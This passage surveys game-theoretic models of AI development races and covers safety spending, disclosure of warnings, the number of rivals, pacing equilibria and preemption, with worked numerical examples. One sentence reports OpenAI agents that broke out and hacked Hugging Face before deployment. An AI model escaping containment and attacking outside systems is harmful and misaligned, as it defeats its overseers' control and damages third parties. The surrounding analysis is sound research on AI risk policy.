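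A less capable team wins whenever it sets its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while team B has 0.7 and chooses 0.4. B trails by 0.2 in capability but sets safety 0.4 lower, so its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3 to A's 0.1. B wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent, compared with 20 percent if A had won.

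The less capable team can win when the teams have different enmities. Let µ = 1, let neither team know any capabilities, and suppose A doesn't mind who succeeds (e = 0) but B would find A's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1). A takes every precaution (s = 1). If B chooses safety level s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2), which is highest at s = 0.82. B then wins two races in three, although it is no more capable than A on average, and the less capable team wins one race in six.

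Beliefs about risk have a similar effect. B might choose 0.4 because it thinks this carries a 20 percent chance of disaster when the real chance is 60 percent. Rendall and colleagues think that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that racing promotes secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

Safety may also lower some teams' scores more than others'. Suppose the score is c − ks, where k is the amount each unit of safety subtracts, and B has a better method with k = 0.25. B can now choose the same safety level as A, 0.8, and still win by 0.5 to 0.1, so the winner changes without any loss of safety.

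Differences in enmity or beliefs matter much less if the leader can see them. If A knows that B will choose a safety level of 0.4, A can drop to just under 0.6 and win, leaving a 40 percent chance of disaster instead of 60. When safety slows both teams equally, the more capable team can always match its rival's score while staying safer by Δ. It therefore prefers winning to losing, no matter how little it minds its rival winning or how much it fears a disaster. A cautious developer could defend racing on these grounds, but the defence gets weaker as the rival cuts its own precautions in response. If B abandons all precautions, A has to go below 0.2 to stay ahead, and then wins with a chance of disaster above 80 percent.

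### When luck matters and losers can do harm

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a probability. If two teams have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. In the example above, B's score is 0.2 higher than A's, so B has a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 5 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

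Luck gives a less capable team another way to win, even when both teams have the same values and beliefs. With private information, the more capable team still has the higher score in equilibrium and is more likely to win, but it can lose to a rival that took fewer precautions. That possibility increases risk, but luck also reduces how much a team can improve its odds by cutting corners, so both teams take more precautions. With no information or private information, the added precautions always outweigh the increased risk, so more luck makes the race safer unless the risk was already zero.

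Luck also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous only when m is above 6. Below that, close rivals gain little from cutting safety, and teams that know they are far apart compete less. Having no information about any team's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as private information at every m.

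Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and rushed to build their own. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were behind in a close race, and they sped up. The theory fits both cases, but it would also have fitted many other outcomes, because nobody measured m or enmity beforehand.

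How much a small lead matters in AI may depend on where progress comes from. A lead is more decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an old one, and less decisive when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If the next system mostly needs more chips and known methods, a small lead probably matters a lot, and publishing capabilities is riskier.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also doubtful, because a developer that comes second still has a powerful system. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. Each team then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. In the decisive limit with two teams, no information and e = 1, the equilibrium safety level becomes s = γµ/2. At µ = 2, the chance of disaster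 rises from zero when only the winner's safety counts (γ = 1) to 50 percent when both teams' safety counts equally (γ = 1/2).

### Warnings that rivals can read

Developers also choose what safety information to disclose, and disclosing it can reveal their systems' capabilities to competitors. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it gave defenders access to the model so they could patch the flaws. Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model existed. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

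*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has proof of a dangerous capability and is deciding whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders reduce the risk. It contains no other information about the developer's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced developers have more to lose from this, and they stay silent more often.

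In an invented example of the equilibrium, 60 percent of developers with such findings are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that a warning came from an advanced developer. A speed-up lowers an advanced developer's payoff by 2 and any other developer's by 1. Issuing a warning is worth 1.4, minus a private loss that varies. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings, and advanced developers are only four-ninths as likely to warn as the others. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced developer to exactly 40 percent, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

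If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 2.1, there are 1.5 times as many warnings. The rival speeds up after three quarters of them instead of half, so speed-ups become 2.25 times as common. An official who checked only the warnings' accuracy and who sent them would notice no change.

Warnings can still be worthwhile. If a developer's only reason to warn is to reduce an accident risk that it shares, it will warn only when the protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. If it judges both correctly, its voluntary warnings make everyone safer on balance. A subsidy removes that assurance because a developer may warn for the money.

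There is little evidence that rivals react this way. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's announcement, but public records don't show that the announcement caused the expansion. The evidence is clearer in a mathematical case. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

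### All-or-nothing caution

A leader that can make small adjustments to its precautions can give up just enough safety to stay ahead, but governments may have cruder options. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can choose only between racing, which carries an assumed 15 percent chance of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. They also allow disaster to be worse than losing to the bitterest enemy. In the 2013 model, the two outcomes are equally bad at e = 1, so a team with that much enmity is no worse off risking disaster when it would otherwise lose the race.

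In Subversion, one of the paper's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which raises the laggard's odds of winning. In one example, the leader would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice, losing safely is worth nothing, and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. With the paper's setting for a fairly predictable race, the leader does better to pause even though the laggard races, and the laggard does better to race. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 percent, and the overall chance of disaster is 5 percent. The two states have the same values and beliefs and differ only in their starting position. The laggard would join the pause only if it thought a disaster was at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

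A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, and here it wins two times in three. Pausing is therefore closer to proceeding with full precautions than to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states agree on how bad a disaster would be, and leave differing beliefs for later work.

In all these models except Ding's, everyone chooses at the same time. Real developers can start carelessly and become careful when a system begins to look dangerous, or start carefully and become careless. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also point out in *Racing to Ruin* that in a static race, one company can't stop in response to seeing another stop.

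### Safety work that speeds a developer up

Every precaution lowers the score c − s, and some experiments support this assumption. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models on two kinds of safety data, which made them less harmful but also less accurate at reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar losses elsewhere, which techniques such as merging models reduced but did not eliminate.

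Other work finds a smaller loss of performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training mix, with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence doesn't justify assuming that safety unavoidably makes models less useful. However, these experiments measure the quality of models, and a developer in a close race could be set back more by months of testing before release than by a small drop in accuracy.

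Some safety work makes a product better. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter original. *Positive Alignment* (2026) credits safety work with helping to make wide public deployment possible. Models now follow instructions more reliably, and they refuse more than 97 percent of harmful requests, up from almost none in the earliest models. A developer whose model is too erratic to sell has less money for chips, so neglecting this kind of safety would slow it down.

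If customers' demands made a team's score highest at a safety level of 0.4, no team would go lower, however intense the rivalry. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal would choose 0.4 instead of the zero they choose in the original model, so the chance of disaster would be 60 percent instead of 100. Commercial incentives would therefore set a minimum level of safety, but above it teams would still trade safety for speed as before.

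The safety customers pay for may not be the kind that prevents disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets encourage care over ordinary product accidents but too little care over catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction. Safety research also has large upfront costs and benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. And buyers have trouble rewarding safety they can't check. A customer can tell within a day whether a model follows instructions, but not whether it would remain safe if it were running most of its developer's research. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that developers can profit from disclosing only flattering test results when no enforceable rule stops them.

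Reducing how much safety precautions slow development should still help if the original model is right. Halving the slowdown has the same effect as doubling µ, and a higher µ never increases the risk. But developers may offset part of the improvement by taking bigger risks, as drivers might go faster with better brakes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that this can weaken or even reverse the benefit when competitors have so far held back from the riskiest technologies, because making those technologies safer also makes them more tempting to use.

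## How the number of rivals and the size of the prize change the pace

In the one-shot race, more teams usually means fewer precautions, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being careless. Two economic models from 2026 show how rivalry affects developers' use of resources, and one estimates how many months rivalry cuts from development time.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

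*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

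When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Building AGI safely is worth 1 to a firm, a rival building it safely is worth 0, and a disaster is worth -1 to every firm. The chance of disaster equals the share of resources the winner spent on speed. A firm that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a rate of 10 percent a year, and firms discount the future by 10 percent a year.

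With five firms, each spends 27 percent on speed in equilibrium. When AGI arrives, each firm has a one-in-five chance of having built it, with an average payoff of about 0.47, and a four-in-five chance that a rival did, with a payoff of −0.27. The overall average is −0.12, so every firm would prefer that AGI never arrived. But no firm can stop the other four, and each would much rather build AGI itself than have a rival build it. With only two firms, each spends 24 percent on speed and the overall average payoff is +0.14.

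In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, and more dangerous if their number is above the critical size. The invented example has the same reversal, which comes from how much firms care about timing. Spending on speed improves a firm's odds of being first and brings forward the date when anyone reaches AGI. Two firms that expect to gain from AGI want it sooner. If both get four times the resources, AGI is coming soon anyway, so hurrying it is worth less and they reduce the share they spend on speed from 24 to 22 percent. Five firms that expect to lose from AGI want it later, which restrains their spending on speed a little. If all five get four times the resources, holding back delays AGI by less, so their speed share rises from 27 to 28 percent.

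The critical number in the example is 2 + 1/D, where D is the harm from a disaster divided by the value of winning. When D = 1, the critical number is three, and three firms spend 25 percent on speed regardless of their resources. When D = 10, the critical number falls to 2.1, so even three firms exceed it.

These changes are small, and they depend on the assumption that risk follows the share of resources spent on safety. If the absolute amount mattered instead, extra resources would make AGI safer in more cases. Still, the reversal complicates proposals to limit each company's computing power, because the same limit could help in a crowded industry and do harm in one with two developers. Nobody has measured whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

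Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A cautious public project could also encourage private developers to be more careful. The model could explain why some executives race while calling for regulation. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want such a rule for selfish reasons.

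### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model assigns dates and probabilities to the race through the takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder to expert-dominating AI. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period, and its safety share stays at 5 percent. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the developers choose.

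The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both, and in Gan's baseline a year of it cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64 percent.

Slowing down therefore means that developers know more about safety when they reach each capability level, but also that they spend longer at each level. Gan combines the two effects in V, the value of a month, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If all developers put half their computing power into research, a month's delay removes about 11 percentage points of cumulative hazard through added knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. V is therefore 8.3 percent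 a month. Because V measures cumulative hazard, it is larger than the change in the probability of catastrophe.

V can also be negative. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, delay would only prolong the exposure, and in Gan's calibration developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how much safety researchers learn in an extra month.

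### The contest for the prize

Developers in the model compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth Π, and each also has a business worth B if it survives. The prize goes to developer n with probability

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N))

where T is the month in which a developer finishes the takeoff period and N is the number of developers. Economists call this a logit contest. It has the same form as the rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for a race with luck, but with arrival dates instead of scores. The parameter κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan's value is 0.075 a month, so being a year ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery that speed doesn't affect.

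Each developer's payoff is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, times a discount for the time it takes to arrive, times its expected winnings:

e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (B + pₙΠ)

Here H is the industry's cumulative hazard and r is the discount rate. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's payoff. In the baseline, each developer's research accounts for 1/N of the hazard.

Suppose all developers are level and one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. It adds V/N to the industry's hazard. In return it gains r, because its payoff comes a month sooner, and it improves its odds of winning the prize. For a small head start, that improvement raises its expected winnings by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers could win. A developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

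V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a racing equilibrium:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A racing developer accepts a month of delay only if the delay meets the threshold on the right-hand side. If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, nobody gains a head start, so developers have no reason to hurry for the prize. The rule that maximizes their joint payoff also includes the whole hazard, and its condition is V = r.

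In the baseline N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle then has three parts:

- 0.25 percent a month from discounting.
- 0.50 percent from the hazard externality, which exists because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds.
- 7.5 percent from the contest, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5.

The total is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the 0.25 percent under a common rule. A delay that removed 5 percent of cumulative hazard would be well worthwhile for the three developers as a group, but each of them would refuse it.

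Gan assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into research and chooses κ to produce that result, so the size of the contest part is not a finding about real companies. The calculation does show that discounting and the externality, at 0.75 percent, fall far short of explaining such fast racing if a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent.

### More developers and larger prizes

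Adding a developer raises the hurdle from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Each developer counts a smaller part of its own hazard, and there is one more rival to take the prize from. The table gives the results in Gan's baseline, where research cannot exceed 95 percent because the other 5 percent goes to safety.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
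|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent still allows research to continue, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share is more than the developer's entire stock at the start. The last row is closer to what a government might try, and it shows how much of the common rule's benefit comes from delays of several years.

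The size of the prize matters as much as the number of rivals. If the prize is a quarter of what developers can win instead of half, and κ stays the same, three developers put only 8 percent of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If it is three quarters, they race at the 95 percent limit. Making a head start half or twice as decisive has almost the same effect, because the condition depends only on the product of κ and π.

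In Gan's experiment, every new developer brings its own computing power, whereas in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms share the same pool. Gan also assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share stays the same as developers join, which is strange, since another developer with dangerous systems would presumably add danger. In another version, each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The contest part of the hurdle then peaks at three developers, and research shares can fall as more join, but total risk still rises with every developer from one to five.

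### Why the contest explains 91 percent of the risk, or 39

Moving from a three-way race to a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. How much of this reduction is due to the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces behind it.

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction of 69 percentage points. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard it adds, the hurdle falls from 8.25 to 2.75 percent a month and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers the chance to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the total reduction.

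The two forces multiply each other. A racing developer gains 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 percent from each month it saves, and because it counts only a third of the hazard, it acts as if that gain were three times as large. Removing either force therefore eliminates most of the risk, and the force removed first is credited with their joint effect. Gan averages over the two orders of removal and attributes 65 percent to the contest.

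The contest explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second, and 44 percent on average. So the prize is the main reason for racing too fast only if one accepts quite high estimates of the danger.

### Safety budgets, open publication and restraint by one developer

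Requiring more safety work lowers the risk, but developers respond by racing faster. If every developer must devote 10 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the share used for research rises from 50 to 59 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. At a safety share of 25 percent, research takes the other 75 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on research would reduce it to 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it lets developers choose their own research shares.

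Developers in this model can put everything into research and safety because revenue from customers doesn't enter their payoffs. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its chips, so the model probably exaggerates how far developers would speed up.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If safety knowledge accumulated 25 percent faster and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers raise their research share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the faster learning rates Gan tries, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

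In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately slows all developers to the pace they would follow under a common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also change the whole industry's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion. The developer would therefore weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, which again gives V = r.

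In practice, a delay in publishing restores the head start, developers can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the results too. The model also covers only the danger of misalignment, so it leaves out criminals or governments who might misuse what developers publish. Developers in the model lose nothing by publishing, but investors who pay billions for research might object to giving all of it away. The result is useful mainly for explaining why secrecy rewards speed.

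Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than restraint by all. If one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction from binding all three. More moderate limits on one developer also achieve less than a third of what they would if they bound everyone.

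According to the Harris School article, competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to slowing down. In Gan's model, they might speed up instead. When one developer slows, a rival becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with three developers, the rival's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half, which also makes the contest closer, and speed is more valuable in a close contest. For small changes, rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline of Π/B = 3 and N = 3 is exactly on the boundary, so rivals initially don't respond to a small slowdown.

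### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

The most important inputs are judgements about a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the three companies from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation. The same source gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that figure as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how fast safety knowledge accumulates. The prize's share of the total, the discount rate and the mix of state and step hazard are Gan's own assumptions.

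The calibration fails if no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. This happens in the following cases:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- The chance of catastrophe after the 12-month pause is above about 49 percent.
- State hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the hazard at full speed.

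Some of these cases are plausible. Gan reports that median forecasts for the takeoff period from AI Futures' own model range from 9 to 18 months, and that AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe in surveys range from 5 to 10 percent. The survey estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would increase the danger, but they are still a reason to be careful with the baseline.

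Developers can still race when a calibration fails. If Gan leaves κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, developers race at the 95 percent limit. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 10 percent, a month of delay is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that applies even without a contest. Developers would then go faster than the assumed 50 percent even if the prize were a lottery. The broad result that racing is faster than a common rule is much more robust than any particular percentage.

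If safety knowledge accumulates at only three quarters of the baseline rate, developers race at the limit and the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent. At half the rate, Gan found no equilibrium in which all developers behave alike. Developers in both models choose once and for all, which leaves out the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find possible when rivals can respond to each other.

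### The case for many competitors

Merging developers might make the race safer, but neither model accounts for the main reason for wanting several, which is to avoid a winner that uses its AI to rule everyone else. Setting N = 1 in Gan's condition gives V = r, so a single developer with no rivals would choose the same pace as a common rule. But the model counts a safe arrival as a success even if the winner then rules everyone else.

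A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose that with three developers, power is spread widely enough that there is only a 10 percent chance of someone abusing a safe AI to dominate the rest. At Gan's baseline, the chance of avoiding both catastrophe and domination is then 0.25 × 0.9, or about 23 percent. A merger that leaves two developers raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 47 percent, so it is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of abuse above 52 percent. But if the merger only reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, it would do more harm than good if the chance of abuse rose above 15 percent. People may therefore disagree about merging developers because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

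Competitors can also check one another by finding flaws in each other's systems and by giving customers and governments an alternative to a developer they distrust. Whether they could also stop a dangerous AI depends on the balance between attack and defence. If three developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of building a dangerous system, and one such system is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is 49 percent, and adding developers raises it further. If two safe systems can contain a dangerous one, a disaster requires at least two failures and its chance is 10 percent, lower than the 20 percent with a single developer. The protection is weaker if the failures aren't independent, and companies that use similar data and training methods may well make the same mistakes.

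*Should there be just one western AGI project* raises the possibility of "races to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. It also points out that ending the race among Western developers might not end the race with China. A single project might speed up or slow down the United States, and China might speed up in response. A single project might be easier to protect from theft because there would be less to defend, but it would also put the best ideas and the most chips in one place, where a successful thief could take everything.

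Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff and also leaves out the ordinary economic benefits to customers of cheaper or better AI. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. That suspicion is reasonable when the leading companies are asking for a slowdown.

These objections are stronger against merging developers than against a common limit on their speed. In Gan's baseline, going from three racing developers to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while a common limit reduces it to 6 percent and leaves all three in business. The limit would have to comply with competition law, although Gan thinks the law can distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output. It would also need enforcement, because a developer that secretly got one month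 ahead would still improve its odds against each rival by about 8 percent.

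## When a leader can afford to slow down

A common limit on speed needs an enforcer, and the leading developers don't have one. They might still hold back if each could see the other's progress and would start racing again as soon as the other did. Fudenberg and Koh work out when firms that care only about profit would hold back in this way. Unlike the developers in Gan's model, these firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment.

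### A safety threshold that rises at its own pace

Each of two firms picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both face a risk of disaster that can grow as that firm gets further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

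A firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Because the first effect (α) is larger than the second (β), both firms earn more when they advance together. The model has no finish line or single prize.

Only the firm in front affects the danger, so a follower can race without adding to it until it draws level. A leader that slows down makes both firms safer. But if two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger alone, because the other is still at the frontier. Pausing above the threshold leaves some danger, since the systems already in use stay dangerous until safety catches up.

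Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a follower races until it catches up, while the leader may race for a while but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at rate g. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that the wait would take too long, in which case they race.

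### Three ranges of danger

Suppose the hazard jumps to a constant λ as soon as capability passes the threshold. For two level firms, pacing instead of racing removes λ but gives up a share 1 − g of their joint profit growth. Both prefer pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A leader whose rival will race no matter what has a harder choice. By slowing to rate g it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth, and it avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing down is still worthwhile if

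λ > (1 − g)α

Below the first cutoff, only racing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

One of their numerical examples is easier to follow if its unit of time is ten years. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's progress, and firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year. These values put the cutoffs at 5 and 10 percent a year. The effective hazard is 9 percent, which falls between them, so either outcome is possible.

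Now suppose one firm is at the threshold with a one-year lead. If it races at once, its expected profits are worth 3.45 years of its current profits. If it slows down, the rival catches up after two years, and the leader's total is 3.70 if both firms then go slowly and 3.40 if both then race. Slowing down is therefore more profitable only if the leader expects the rival to slow down too once they are level.

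In the range where both outcomes are possible, firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Each firm keeps to rate g as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure. The threat fails when the hazard is below the first cutoff, because both firms would rather race anyway. The most profitable cooperation also isn't always the safest, since in some cases firms could earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

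Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. If safety stood still in the example, the cutoffs would double to 10 and 20 percent a year, because holding back would mean giving up all growth. Firms also have less reason to pace once safety has fallen far behind. With a constant hazard of 9 percent, evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months. Firms that have let safety fall two years behind would therefore keep racing, although they would have paced if they had started earlier.

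### Progress that rivals can't see

A developer can break a promise to go slowly by racing internally and releasing nothing. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival and earns profits only after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever.

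The lag determines whether firms can sustain pacing only when the hazard is in the middle range. At lower hazards pacing fails whatever the lag, and at higher hazards firms can sustain it whatever the lag. In the ten-year example with a constant hazard, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 5 months at a hazard of 5.5 percent a year, 10 months at 6 percent and six years at 9 percent. A small disagreement about the danger can therefore matter more than months of secrecy.

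In the one-shot race, by contrast, public information often made close rivals cut their precautions. The results differ because firms in the newer model can respond to what they see. A firm has less to gain from sprinting if it knows its rival would quickly notice.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the lag. That works only if their findings reach rivals, which Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment were partly meant to prevent. An evaluator who reports privately to a government may give officials a reason to act, but doesn't let a rival respond. The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, but the OpenAI agents that broke out and hacked Hugging Face show that a system can do harm before then.

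### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are each ready to deploy human-level AI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, each player loses D, whoever deployed the system. The player that deploys first keeps a share 1 − S of the value, and the other gets S. Their payoffs are

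first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels when a player compares going first with going second, so going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize (S = 0), deployment costs 10 and is safe with probability 0.8, and a disaster costs each player 1,000. Each player prefers to go first once the prize, V, exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a negative expected value until V reaches 262.5. If a disaster costs 10,000 instead, the second threshold rises to 2,512.5 and the first stays at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, so a frightening accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules about liability or sharing the prize.

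The result depends on what happens to a player that waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway and is equally safe, so waiting doesn't prevent the disaster. Suppose instead there is a chance q that nobody deploys if this player waits, and that this outcome is worth zero. With S = 0, deployment then pays only if

πV > I + q(1 − π)D

A player that is sure its rival will deploy (q = 0) can ignore the size of the disaster, but the size matters as soon as q is above zero. In the example, q = 0.1 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, and q = 0.5 raises it to 137.5.

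A player that considers itself safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Tan calls the extra gain a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference in safety that the player perceives. If D is 1,000 and a player thinks its system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing.

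One remedy is to make the first player post collateral, which it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan finds that a private liability of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, would raise the deployment threshold to the social optimum, but concedes that nobody could post that much. Another remedy is to share the prize, which raises the payoff from waiting. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the second player about 49 percent of the value has the same effect as the full liability.

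### When self-interest favours a halt

Roussel and colleagues find that a halt can serve a state's own interest. In their model, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none otherwise. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is how much better a safe win is than a safe loss.

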